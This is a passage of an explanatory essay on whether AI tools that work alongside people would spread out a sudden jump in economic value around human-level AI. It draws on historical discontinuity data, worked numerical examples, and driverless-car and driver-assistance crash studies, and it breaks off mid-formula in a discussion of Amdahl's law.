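# Would technologies that complement human labour soften a sudden AI-driven change in economic value?

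## What would a jump in economic value be, and why might AI cause one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do many of the tasks that make up human jobs, and they may one day do whole jobs as well as people do. Forecasters call a system that could do this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they disagree about what would happen to the economy around the time it appears. Some expect the value of AI to rise suddenly, because a machine good enough to take over a whole job would by then be far better than any person at parts of it. Others expect that people would already have been using those superhuman abilities for years through tools that assist workers, so most of the gain would have come earlier and gradually. Such tools are human-complementary technologies, which make a person's work more valuable while the person still does part of it.

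Both views appear in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which lists eleven arguments for expecting sudden progress and replies to each. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace introduced the list in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), complaining that years of debate on the subject had changed hardly anyone's mind. The stakes are partly political. AI Impacts thinks a large jump in something is arguably necessary for a single party to gain a decisive lead over everyone else, or for the world to face one all-important moment of deployment. Three of the eleven arguments concern how economic value in particular might jump while the underlying technology improves steadily. Judging them requires some agreement on what a jump is and what "value" refers to.

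### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the excess would have taken at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020), a historical survey, gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

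The method leaves out first appearances. When a company builds the first scooter of a new brand, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress because the number had never changed before. Every new product causes a jump like this on some measure, so we would learn little from including them.

In its list of arguments, AI Impacts put the base rate of discontinuities very low. It had verified about five that put a trend more than ten years ahead of its earlier path, and knew of several other likely cases. The historical survey covered 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs, and found 88 discontinuities of that size, produced by 63 separate events. Ten of those events put a trend more than a century ahead of a clear earlier path. Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large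 jumps are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

Each trend averaged about 0.001 large, clear discontinuities a year, or roughly a one per cent chance of one in any given decade. This overstates the rate for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But these discontinuities matter more than their rarity suggests, because they accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends.

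Years of past progress are an awkward unit for measuring jumps in a field that moves as fast as AI. They measure how far an advance departs from its own trend, and when the trend is steep, even a small departure can have large consequences. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company Anthropic announced in April 2026, drew wide attention for its skill at turning software flaws into working attacks. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and placed the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The advance would have had to be about seventeen times larger to reach the ten-year mark. Yet Epoch AI also judged that wide access to such a model would probably force defenders to fix flaws much faster than they do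 now.

### Jumps, bends and steep climbs

A jump in level moves a measure onto a higher line, while a jump in the growth rate makes the line steeper from where it already was. Land speed records show a change in growth rate alone. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, progress went from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series. High-temperature superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance at temperatures well above the old records, show both kinds of jump. One compound in 1987 put the record temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the yearly rate of progress afterwards was about fourteen times what it had been. Grace found that the two often occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided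 with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

AI has recently shown the same mixture. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the best fit for three of four measures of ability was two separate lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allow only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

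Change can also be very fast without any jump. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true step from a slope steep enough to look like a step from a distance. Whether an observer reports a jump may depend on the growth curve they expected. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against exponential growth in ship size, it was a discontinuity of around 400 years. But British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards a point where it becomes vertical, and measured against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

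The researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for a sudden takeoff that doesn't require drawing trend lines. He calls a takeoff "slow" if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the same ratio to estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory. It found two apparent exceptions, periods in which the economy doubled without having previously doubled at even a quarter of that speed. Both fell before 3,000 BC, and the data for the earlier one are sparse, so a fast takeoff would be the first such exception in five thousand years. A slow takeoff could still be alarming, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and AI that speeds up AI research might accelerate growth further. Softening a jump here means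 spreading the gains over years instead of having them arrive all at once, though growth could still be very fast.

### Which value?

The *Great Eastern* was a discontinuity in ship size but failed as a business. Its holds were never full, it lost money for years, and its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable. The first transatlantic cable, in 1858, sent short messages at a speed about two thousand years ahead of trend. But it carried only 98 words in 16 hours, and Grace estimates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have crossed faster by ship. Ship weight and the speed of a short message are technical metrics, or at best measures of a single feature. A value metric measures what people want from a technology, such as revenue, output, or cost for a given result.

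The historical survey offers some support, though weak, for the idea that value changes more smoothly than product features do. Sixteen of its trends measured features of products, such as size or firing rate, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each; the other 22 averaged 0.7. Only three trends came close to measuring all-things-considered value, including the real price of books and the cost-effectiveness of explosives, and none showed a discontinuity. Three trends is a very small sample, and Grace adds that these were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

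Economic value can also lag behind technical progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, distinguishes how fast AI systems gain ability from how fast the economy adopts them. If ability grew rapidly but adoption was slow, laboratories would make great progress with little visible effect elsewhere.

"Economic value" can also mean AI revenue (what customers pay for AI), total output (everything an economy produces, valued at its prices) or wages (what people earn for their labour), and the same event can affect each differently. Suppose a firm pays translators a million dollars a year, then replaces them all with an AI service that does the same work for half a million. Annual AI revenue immediately rises by half a million dollars. Total output does not rise at first, because the firm produces the same translations as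 before. It rises later by whatever the translators produce in new work and whatever the saved money helps produce. The translators' wages fall to zero until they find other work.

Economists have found the same kind of divergence in more careful settings. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's warning that cost savings are not the same as welfare gains. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which people and AI systems sort themselves into competing firms. It splits each wage change into a technology effect, which changes what a worker is worth within existing firms, and a reorganisation effect, which follows as firms change their size and membership. The two effects can push wages in opposite directions, so wages may fall when the technology effect alone would predict a rise, or the reverse.

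The effect of a new technology depends largely on how it combines with the people already doing the work. Economists call one input a complement of another if it raises the other's value. A navigation device complements a taxi driver because it helps the driver get more passengers to the right address in an hour. A substitute takes another input's place, as a ticket machine replaces a clerk. Whether a device is a complement or a substitute depends on how much of the work one is looking at. The navigation device substitutes for the driver's memory of the streets, but it complements the driver because somebody still has to drive.

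Imas and colleagues give a numerical example of how much complements can matter. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Producing anything takes both skills, and the model combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays low whenever either skill is low. A firm made up only of coders has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. In a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers, the average of each skill is 5, and so is the firm's competence. This mix raises a coder's wage from 1.49 to 4.13 in the model's units, even though the coder is no better at coding.

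### Payoff thresholds

Gradual technical progress can cause a jump in value when the payoff has a threshold. A boat whose range grows by a mile a year can't carry anyone to the next island until the year its range covers the distance, when it becomes very useful. If machine ability has a similar threshold, steady progress could produce a sudden gain in economic value or in power.

AI Impacts replies that people can see large, isolated gains in advance. If a certain advance promises an outsized gain, developers will spend increasing amounts to reach it, until the spending uses up most of the gain. In the group's example, guns now fire at 100 metres per second and extra speed is generally worth little, but a gun that fires at just over 500 metres per second would be a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500.

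Some invented prices illustrate the reply. An ordinary gun costs $100 and is worth about that to its buyer, so the fast gun would be worth $10,000. Making a fast gun would cost $50,000 today, and that cost falls by 10 per cent a year. For fifteen years nobody makes one, because it would cost more than it is worth. In the sixteenth year the cost drops to about $9,270 and the gun goes on sale. The speed of the best gun on the market rises fivefold at once, but the buyer gets only $1.08 of use for each dollar, compared with $1.00 from the old gun. A year later the figure is $1.20, and ten years after the launch it is a little over $3. The technical metric jumped at the launch, while value for money rose gradually as the cost kept falling. Developers in a hurry could have launched earlier by accepting a higher cost, but the gun would still have had to be worth buying, and it would not have been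 a bargain on its first day.

The investment reply works less well where most of the cost comes before the first sale. Suppose developers spend heavily on designing the fast gun and can then make copies for $100 each. Competition to develop it may still drive up spending until the project as a whole earns only an ordinary return. But that money was spent before the guns arrived, so the usefulness of the guns produced that year still jumps. Software has this cost structure, so for AI the reply is a stronger argument against a jump in measures that subtract development costs than against a jump in revenue or yearly output.

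AI Impacts also argues that cheap copying adds little value, because a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one already running on every machine. This holds for audio players. It doesn't hold at a real threshold, where the slightly worse version is by assumption worth a hundredth as much, as with the gun that fires at 490 metres per second.

The best-known real case is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice its power. Early nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power, a jump equal to around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But as with the imaginary gun, they were not cheaper for their power at first. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost about $335 million in 2014 dollars and released the energy of 20,000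 tons of TNT. That is $16,800 per ton, compared with about $10,500 for TNT itself. Spreading the cost of the whole wartime project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the figure to $111,000 per ton. Much later, an American plan for 3,000 new weapons implied something like $400 per ton, on very rough numbers.

Nuclear weapons fit the investment story less well than they appear to. The TNT prices cover only the explosive material, whereas the nuclear figures cover the complete weapon, and one aircraft could deliver what would otherwise have taken a whole fleet and its crews. A measure that included delivery might well show a jump. Grace (2015) herself pointed out a deeper problem in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*. In the investment story, developers watch a project get cheaper and start when it first becomes worthwhile. But no one had considered investing in nuclear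 weapons and decided against it. A few years before the first bomb, most physicists did not think such a weapon was possible, and once governments took the idea seriously, they spent a significant share of national output on it. The similarity in cost to TNT may have been luck.

The reply therefore depends on foresight, which varies. With intercontinental missiles, observers had it or could have had it. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must start out at about 7,000 knots, many times faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Arriving when it did, the first missile with that range was bound to beat the speed record by centuries' worth of progress, and Grace notes that anyone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this. AI seems closer to the missile than to the bomb in this respect, since its developers have aimed openly at human-level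 systems for years. But people can foresee the goal without knowing how much it will cost to reach or which improvement will prove decisive.

If discontinuities in value metrics proved to be common, AI Impacts would take payoff thresholds only slightly more seriously, because a general tendency would give no reason to single out AGI. It would also take a threshold more seriously if it were unforeseen, or if developers had already paid the costs of reaching it before anyone could use the result.

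### Competing with people

One version of the threshold argument does single out AGI. Human labour goes into nearly everything an economy produces, and a technology seldom overtakes anything so widely used. If a machine costs the same as a person, improving its work from slightly worse than the person's to slightly better might take it from few buyers to the whole market. The threshold is the human level of performance, so the argument doesn't require any level of intelligence to be special in itself.

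People differ, however, in every skill that employers pay for, and a machine that outperforms the weakest practitioners may need decades to reach the best. Chess programs took around 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman play according to AI Impacts (2020), and Go programs took over 30. In StarCraft, a strategy video game, programs took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. If machines become useful to some employers at the bottom of that range and to others only at the top, demand for them grows over the whole period. Even compared with one particular person, a machine rarely pulls ahead all at once, because a job contains many tasks and the machine will be better at some and worse at others. There is a sharp threshold only if an employer has to choose either the person or the machine for every task.

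AI has crossed the range of human performance much more quickly in some tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image-recognition programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but only three more to match a trained one. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that progress in Go looks gradual or abrupt depending on the starting point. Programs spent twenty years improving from a level at which they lost even to children playing with a heavy handicap, then went from never having beaten a professional to defeating one of the world's greatest players within six months.

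An older idea behind the quick cases is that all humans fall within a narrow range of ability. According to this argument, the slowest and cleverest people have nearly identical brains, so a machine improving across the whole space of possible minds will pass from the level of one to the level of the other almost at once. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes this argument but rejects it. A commenter in the online discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* defends a similar view, arguing that where an ability has a natural scale, such as running speed, the very best people are often only two to three times as good as the very worst.

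Even if the commenter is right, the time a machine takes to cross a threefold range depends on how fast it improves. At 10 per cent a year, the crossing takes between eleven and twelve years. At a doubling every year, it takes about nineteen months. A narrow human range therefore produces a jump only if progress is also very fast, and progress has been getting faster. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a broad index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The reply that human ability varies widely was strongest for chess, and it weakens each time progress accelerates. When progress is very fast, the change would be a steep climb that some employers would have trouble telling from a jump.

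AI Impacts would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow in some dimension of thought that matters everywhere. The model of Imas and colleagues suggests another way back for the argument, through firms instead of individuals. Employment changes gradually in their model when AI replaces workers inside firms that employ both, and suddenly when firms made up of AI systems outcompete firms made up of people. The difference turns on coordination, the ability of agents to build on one another's work. In their illustrative example the most productive size for a firm is

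m* = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1,

where c is the average coordination of its members. At c = 0.75, the value they give to most of the people in the example, the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. From c = 1 upwards there is no best size: a bigger firm is always more productive per member, and large AI firms can take over the market. Coordination may improve smoothly all the way, and the structure of the industry will still tip. The authors present this as a scenario that follows from their assumptions and not as a forecast, and they describe today's AI systems as fairly poor at coordinating. But it is a threshold in competition with humans that variety among individual workers does not remove.

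### Uneven skills

The remaining argument starts from the fact that a job takes several skills, which machines acquire at different times. It doesn't depend on a threshold in nature or on human ability spanning a narrow range.

Suppose a job requires several skills, and a machine's level in each rises smoothly over time. The machine can replace a person only once it has reached the person's level in every skill, so replacement happens when the last skill catches up. By then the machine has long passed the human level in the others. When it takes over, the quality of the work that depends on those other skills jumps from the human level to the machine's, even though each of the machine's skills improved smoothly.

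AI Impacts illustrates this with self-driving cars. By the time regulators find such a car safe enough in all circumstances, it may be far better than any person at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might leap when the cars become common. With made-up numbers, suppose the car's ability to notice cyclists doubles every two years and passed the human level six years before its handling of strange traffic situations did. When the car replaces human drivers, it is eight times as good as a person at noticing cyclists. If human drivers had been improving at this by one per cent a year, the change amounts to about 209 years of earlier progress. In the historical survey, anything above a hundred years counts as a large discontinuity, so smooth progress and a six-year delay are enough to produce one in this example.

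Something like this happened with transatlantic flight. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners were averaging a few years later, but it could fly only a few hundred feet, so it was useless for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes then steadily gained speed and range. When their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed, in 1919, the first non-stop flight averaged around four times the speed of the best liner, and the record for carrying a military payload across the ocean jumped by the equivalent of some 350 years of progress. Grace treats this as a case where slow gains in one dimension, speed, all counted at once when another, range, passed a minimum. She leaves open whether the pattern is common. If it were, the case that uneven skills could cause a jump would be much stronger.

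The same reasoning applies to AI across many jobs at once. The first machine able to replace people at a wide variety of tasks would be superhuman at most of the skills involved, and there could be jumps at around the same time on all the dimensions where it was furthest ahead. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on progress beyond human-level AI, lists as an open question whether this unevenness is a basic property of AI or only appears when machines are compared with humans. The argument holds either way, because employers have shaped jobs around the mix of skills that people happen to have, and a machine with any other mix will look uneven compared with people. But the argument also assumes that the machine's early strengths go unused until it replaces people, whereas a driver with a good cyclist alarm would have had some of the benefit before then.

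## How could tools that work alongside people spread the jump out?

The main reply from AI Impacts to the uneven skills argument is that a machine can usually take over part of a job while a person keeps the rest. On this view, people can use the machine's strongest skills, through tools, well before its weakest skills are good enough for it to work alone. By the time it replaces them, its strongest skills are already in use, so replacement adds only the value the tools had not already delivered.

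AI Impacts gives the example of car navigation. Driverless cars will not cause a leap in how well cars find their way, because human drivers already let computers choose their routes. AI Impacts concedes that a person with a tool is less efficient than a fully integrated system, and that people cannot use some of a computer's skills at all. For example, if a computer can drive fast but not safely, a human driver who is still steering cannot use its speed.

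AI Impacts also argues from the historical record that uneven skills do not often cause large jumps. When one process replaces another, the new one will probably be far better in some respects and barely adequate in others. Such replacements happen all the time, so if this unevenness often caused large jumps, they would be common, but they are rare. This is a good reason to expect few jumps, but it doesn't help identify the exceptions. Transatlantic flight was an exception because an aeroplane's speed could not be used to improve a liner.

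AI Impacts considers the uneven skills argument answered unless researchers have missed a pattern of such jumps, or unless complementary tools would for some reason do little to soften the effect for AGI. The second condition matters more if AI abilities remain uneven, and Helen Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that they will remain extremely uneven.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a job needs several skills, and a person has a level of 10 in each. A machine starts at zero in all of them, then gains 4 a year in its best skill and 1 a year in its worst. In year 10 it matches the person in its worst skill and has reached 40 in its best. If nobody has used the machine until then, the level of its best skill that goes into the job jumps from 10 to 40.

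Now suppose the person can use the machine as a tool. The transfer fraction, k, is the share of the machine's skill that she can use while she still does the job. With k = 0.6, the tool is worse than her own judgement until the machine's skill reaches 16.7, a little after year 4. After that, the skill in use climbs by 2.4 a year, reaching 24 in year 10. Replacing her with the machine then raises it to 40, a 1.67-fold jump. The extra 16 units would have taken 6.7 years at the earlier rate.

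The general formula follows from one assumption, that people ignore a tool that would make them worse. Let m be the machine's skill at the time of replacement and h the person's. Just before replacement the skill in use is whichever is larger, h or km. Just after, it is m. So

size of jump = m / max(h, km) = min(m/h, 1/k).

| Transfer fraction k | Skill in use just before replacement | Size of jump | Years of earlier progress |
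|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4-fold | undefined, as the skill in use had never risen |
| 0.6 | 24 | 1.67-fold | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 1.25-fold | 2.5 |
| 1 | 40 | none | 0 |

A poor tool doesn't reduce the jump. If k is 0.25 or less, the person does at least as well without the tool when the machine takes over, so the jump is still fourfold.

A decent tool limits how many times over value can jump, however far ahead the machine gets. Suppose the machine's worst axis improves half as fast, so that replacement comes in year 20 with the best axis at 80. Without tools the jump doubles to eightfold. With k = 0.6 it is still 1.67-fold, from 48 to 80, but it now equals 13.3 years of earlier progress, twice as many as before. With straight-line progress over T years, the jump equals T(1 − k)/k years if the tool is good enough to use. To keep the jump below AI Impacts' ten-year mark, k must be above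 a half when replacement takes 10 years and above two-thirds when it takes 20.

The argument that complementary tools soften the jump works better when progress is exponential. In the earlier cyclist example, where the machine's skill doubled every two years, the discontinuity was about 209 years of progress. With a tool that transfers 0.6 of the skill, the remaining 1.67-fold jump is worth about a year and a half of progress at the rate drivers were used to by then. The tool replaces most of the jump with faster growth that begins when the tool first becomes worth using.

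All of this assumes that k is constant, but it may vary. A person might be able to use help only up to some fixed limit, because she can follow only so much advice or react only so fast. If that limit is 15 units, then by year 10 she is using 0.375 of the machine's skill and the jump is 2.7-fold. Each further improvement in the machine would make the jump larger. Much of the disagreement about the reply could be restated as a disagreement over whether people can use a steady share of a machine's skill or only a fixed amount.

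A study of taxi drivers gives some support to the assumption that people gain only when the tool is better than they are. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues studied an AI system that suggests routes where passengers are likely to be waiting. It cut the time spent cruising empty only for low-skilled drivers, and narrowed the productivity gap between them and high-skilled drivers by 14 per cent. In the formula, the high-skilled drivers already had an h above km, while k was zero for the many less-skilled drivers who, according to the University of Tokyo's description of the research, did not use the app even though it could have helped them a lot.

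### Separating one skill from the rest

Tools can deliver a skill early only if it can be separated from other skills. Route-finding is easy to separate because it produces advice that a driver can follow a minute later. Even so, navigation tools do not fully take over route-finding. *PureNav* (2024), which proposes a new navigation service, cites studies in which many people left the recommended route because it was complicated, because the positioning was inaccurate or because they did not know the road.

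Noticing cyclists is a harder case, and enough driverless cars are now on the road for a rough test of AI Impacts' original example. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It estimates that average human drivers in those places would have had 93 crashes that injured pedestrians and 65 that injured cyclists over the same distance. Its cars had 7 and 9, so they went about ten times as far between such crashes when the two groups are combined.

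Drivers with the equivalent tool have gained much less. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by a partnership of carmakers and the American government, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced frontal injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5 per cent, so a driver can go about 1.09 times as far between such crashes. If the two sets of figures were comparable, the implied k would be about 0.11, and replacing a driver who has the tool with a driverless car would bring a ninefold improvement. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports a more favourable estimate from 2022, in which automatic braking cut pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent. On that estimate, the driverless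 car would still bring about a sevenfold improvement.

The figures are not really comparable. Waymo's come from the company itself and cover surface streets in a handful of cities, with the human benchmark adjusted for unreported crashes. PARTS could tell whether a car had the braking system but not whether it was switched on. Above all, a driverless car can avoid cyclists by slowing down early or giving them more room, whereas the tool can only brake at the last moment. This last difference is a flaw in the comparison, but it also weakens the reply, because it means that part of the value of seeing well depends on also controlling the car.

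The result is very different for crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle in front. PARTS found that ordinary automatic braking cut the rate of these crashes by 49 per cent, and the reduction grew from 44 to 53 per cent with newer versions. A single transfer fraction for "driving" would hide the fact that some superhuman skills reach people through tools while others, in the same car, mostly don't.

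The poor result for pedestrians and cyclists may be temporary. The first two generations of one early system could detect only bicycles travelling parallel to the car. According to *Subaru's bicyclist detection shows positive results* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety), the system reduced crashes with those bicycles by 29 per cent but had only a minor effect on bicycle crashes overall. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2025), in *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems*, explain that this design missed so much because the paths of the car and bicycle crossed in 56 per cent of police-reported crashes between them. They also tested two 2023 models against a moving bicycle target. In daylight, both cars avoided or nearly avoided the target, whether it was crossing their path or ahead of them. At night with low beams, they barely slowed down when approaching it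 from behind.

A system that worked well in all of these situations would be relevant to 28,600 police-reported crashes a year, about nine-tenths of those that Kidd and colleagues examined, though it would not necessarily prevent them all. It seems that tools could largely transfer the skill of noticing cyclists, but so far they have done so only in part. The size of the jump depends on how good the tools are when driverless cars replace human drivers, so it matters which improves sooner. In the cities where Waymo operates, driverless cars arrived while the tools still had trouble in the dark. But the cars have spread gradually, so cyclists there have not seen a tenfold improvement in the traffic as a whole.

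In office work, the difficulty is more often that a skill is useful only together with other tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) examined which tasks clients request together in online job postings. AI-related jobs contained an average of 3.35 distinct tasks, against 3.19 in other jobs. Some, for instance, combined AI-generated video with the editing and motion graphics that make it usable. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the reply, since clients are already buying the machine's skill along with human work around it.

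Imas and colleagues describe an AI strength that would be much harder to give workers through tools. Copies of one AI model can in principle pass each other a complete record of unfinished work, while a person who takes over from a colleague gets a summary that leaves things out. A worker with an AI tool can get the model's answers, but she can't take over work the way a copy of the model could. For now this strength is mostly potential. In research that Imas and colleagues cite, teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, partly because agents lost context when handing work to one another.

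### Problems that neither side can solve alone

The tools discussed so far only make people better at things they can already do. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) model a further gain, in which people and machines together solve problems that neither could solve alone.

Every problem in the model has two dimensions of difficulty, each measured from 0 to 1. A worker or a machine can solve a problem only by knowing enough in both dimensions. The machine knows more than the person in one and less in the other. Knowledge is also tacit, meaning that nobody can tell in advance who can solve a given problem. The machine therefore tries every problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person.

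Suppose a person has 0.4 in calculation and 0.8 in judgement, and a machine has 0.9 and 0.3. If difficulties are spread evenly, the person can solve 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of problems and the machine 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 per cent. Both can solve the easiest 12 per cent, so working separately they cover 47 per cent. For another 25 per cent, only the machine has enough calculation and only the person has enough judgement. If she can combine the machine's calculation with her own judgement, the pair can solve these too, bringing the total to 72 per cent.

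Ide and Talamàs call this combining "integration". In their model, it succeeds on a fraction θ of the in-between problems, from none at θ = 0 to all at θ = 1. This θ is similar to the transfer fraction, but it measures problems solved instead of units of skill. θ may be low at present. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI tools tend either to solve a problem or to fail, and have been bad at producing partial progress. A person would need that partial progress to finish the job.

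Once the machine's judgement improves to match the person's 0.8, it can solve 72 per cent of problems by itself. If an employer had refused to use it until then, the share solved would jump from 32 to 72 per cent. With perfect integration, the share was already 72 per cent, so replacing the person with the machine does not change it. With no integration, the share climbs steadily from 47 to 72 per cent without a jump, because each gain in judgement lets the machine solve a few more problems.

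AI Impacts' reply argues that there is no jump here because machines need not replace people all at once. A machine can try each problem first and a person can take the ones it fails to solve, so the gains arrive earlier.

This model assumes, however, that a failed attempt takes some time but does no damage, and that the machine detects the failure. A driverless car that fails at a difficult junction may hit someone before a person can take over. An office cannot safely let a machine try tasks first if its wrong answers look like right ones. In such work, an employer may have to wait to use the machine until it is good enough at everything, as in the uneven skills argument.

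Pay can also change a lot while output stays smooth. When computing power is plentiful, the person's wage in the model equals the chance of solving a problem that the machine has already failed on. With perfect integration and the numbers above, this is 0.45 / 0.73, or about 0.62. By the time the machine's judgement has risen to 0.5, the wage has fallen to 0.49, even though the pair still solves 72 per cent of problems. With less than perfect integration, the wage can rise or fall. The machine takes over some problems that the person would have solved, which lowers the wage, and others on which she would have wasted her time, which raises it.

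### The cost of working together

People have to build these tools, learn to use them and check their output. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) separates the gross gain from a human–AI team, measured as a reduction in errors, from the net gain after accounting for the minutes, staff hours or money the interaction uses. For example, a hospital might decide that an extra minute of expert review is worth adding only if it reduces errors by some minimum amount.

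In the worked example, suppose that supervising the tool uses up the equivalent of 5 units of skill. With k = 0.6, the tool becomes worth using after a little more than six years instead of four, and the net skill in use in year 10 is 19 instead of 24. If a machine working alone needs no supervision, replacement brings a 2.1-fold jump, because it recovers the skill spent on supervision at the same time as it brings the rest of the machine's skill into use. A fixed burden like this matters less as the machine's skill grows, but a burden that grows with the machine's output, such as checking every line it writes, permanently lowers k.

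Tools may still be cheaper than full replacement. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates the costs of automating tasks that involve vision. For most tasks worth automating at all, the cheapest choice is to automate part of the work and leave the least predictable part to people. When each firm pays for its own system, the high fixed cost of development makes automation worthwhile only for the largest firms and the most standardised tasks. Many more tasks become worth automating when firms share that cost through an AI service.

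This partly supports the reply, since it suggests firms will have a financial reason to use machines alongside people before they can do without them. But in the same model, sharing the cost also moves the cheapest choice towards better systems and more automation. Cheaper AI therefore brings tools to more workplaces, but also shortens the time during which tools are the best option there.

### Whether buyers want the better skill

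A fourfold jump in one skill does not necessarily produce a fourfold jump in economic value, because somebody has to be willing to pay for the improvement, and for many skills there is little to gain from being far above the human level. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* leaves out any extra value from exceeding human accuracy, and suggests adding it as an extension of the model. If exceeding human accuracy really added no value, uneven skills could not cause a jump in value, with or without tools. It probably adds little for reading a printed label but a lot for detecting tumours.

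Computer navigation saves drivers a modest amount of time. According to *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Google Maps routing reduced travel time by 6.5 per cent on average in a simulation the company ran in Salt Lake City. No matter how well computers choose routes, they can't shorten the roads or remove the traffic lights. So even if nobody had used computer navigation before driverless cars, its arrival might have cut journey times by only a few per cent. Navigation clearly shows how a tool can deliver a skill early, but it is weak evidence that tools have ever absorbed a large jump in value.

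The way a job combines skills can also shrink a jump. Suppose the job in the worked example depends equally on the machine's best and worst axes, and its value is their harmonic mean, the average that Imas and colleagues use for coding and writing. The unaided person scores 10. The machine that replaces her has 40 on one axis and 10 on the other, so it scores 16. Without the tool, a fourfold jump in skill on the best axis therefore multiplies value by 1.6. A person using a tool with k = 0.6 has 24 and 10, so she scores 14.1, and replacing her with the machine raises value by only 13 per cent. If buyers cared only about the best axis, value would jump fourfold without the tool and 1.67-fold with it.

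## Does value jump when the last human step is removed?

A driver can follow a machine's directions when she is ready for them, but she can't work at its speed. An AI system may read a contract in four seconds, but if a lawyer has to read it herself before she signs, the client waits for the lawyer. The human step also limits what firms gain from being able to copy machines and run them all night.

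A firm that wants twice as much work from an AI system can start a second copy within minutes. If a person has to check each copy's output, the firm also needs a second person, who may need years of training. AI Impacts responds to the argument about easy copying by saying that a slightly worse program already runs everywhere. But software that needs a checker for each copy can't run everywhere, because there are only so many people. The first version that needs no checker could therefore spread to many more machines than its predecessor.

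Someone who works 40 hours a week is absent for more than three-quarters of it, so work that a machine finishes on Friday evening waits for them until Monday. *Between Spark and Silicon*, a paper on AI in chip design, notes that speeding up a machine may save no time if its output was already done before a compulsory review slot.

People using a strong model can also produce worse work than the model would alone. The blogger Joe Fuqua describes a study by Merali in which the strongest models, working alone, averaged above 6 on a seven-point scale, while unassisted people scored about 3.5. People who used a model scored about 4.35, whether the model was an early one or a much stronger one. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by only about 8 per cent. The people in this study seem to have gained a fixed amount of quality from using a model, so the share of the model's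 quality they could use fell as the models improved.

### A ten-hour job

Suppose a job takes 10 hours, and one of those hours is a step that only a person can do. Machines learn to do the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, in 0.09 hours. The job now takes 1.09 hours, which is about nine times faster. Later, machines learn to do the last step 100 times faster too. The job then takes 0.1 hours, or six minutes, which is 10.9 times faster again.

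The first gain has a ceiling, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If a person needs a fraction f of the original time and machines do the rest s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

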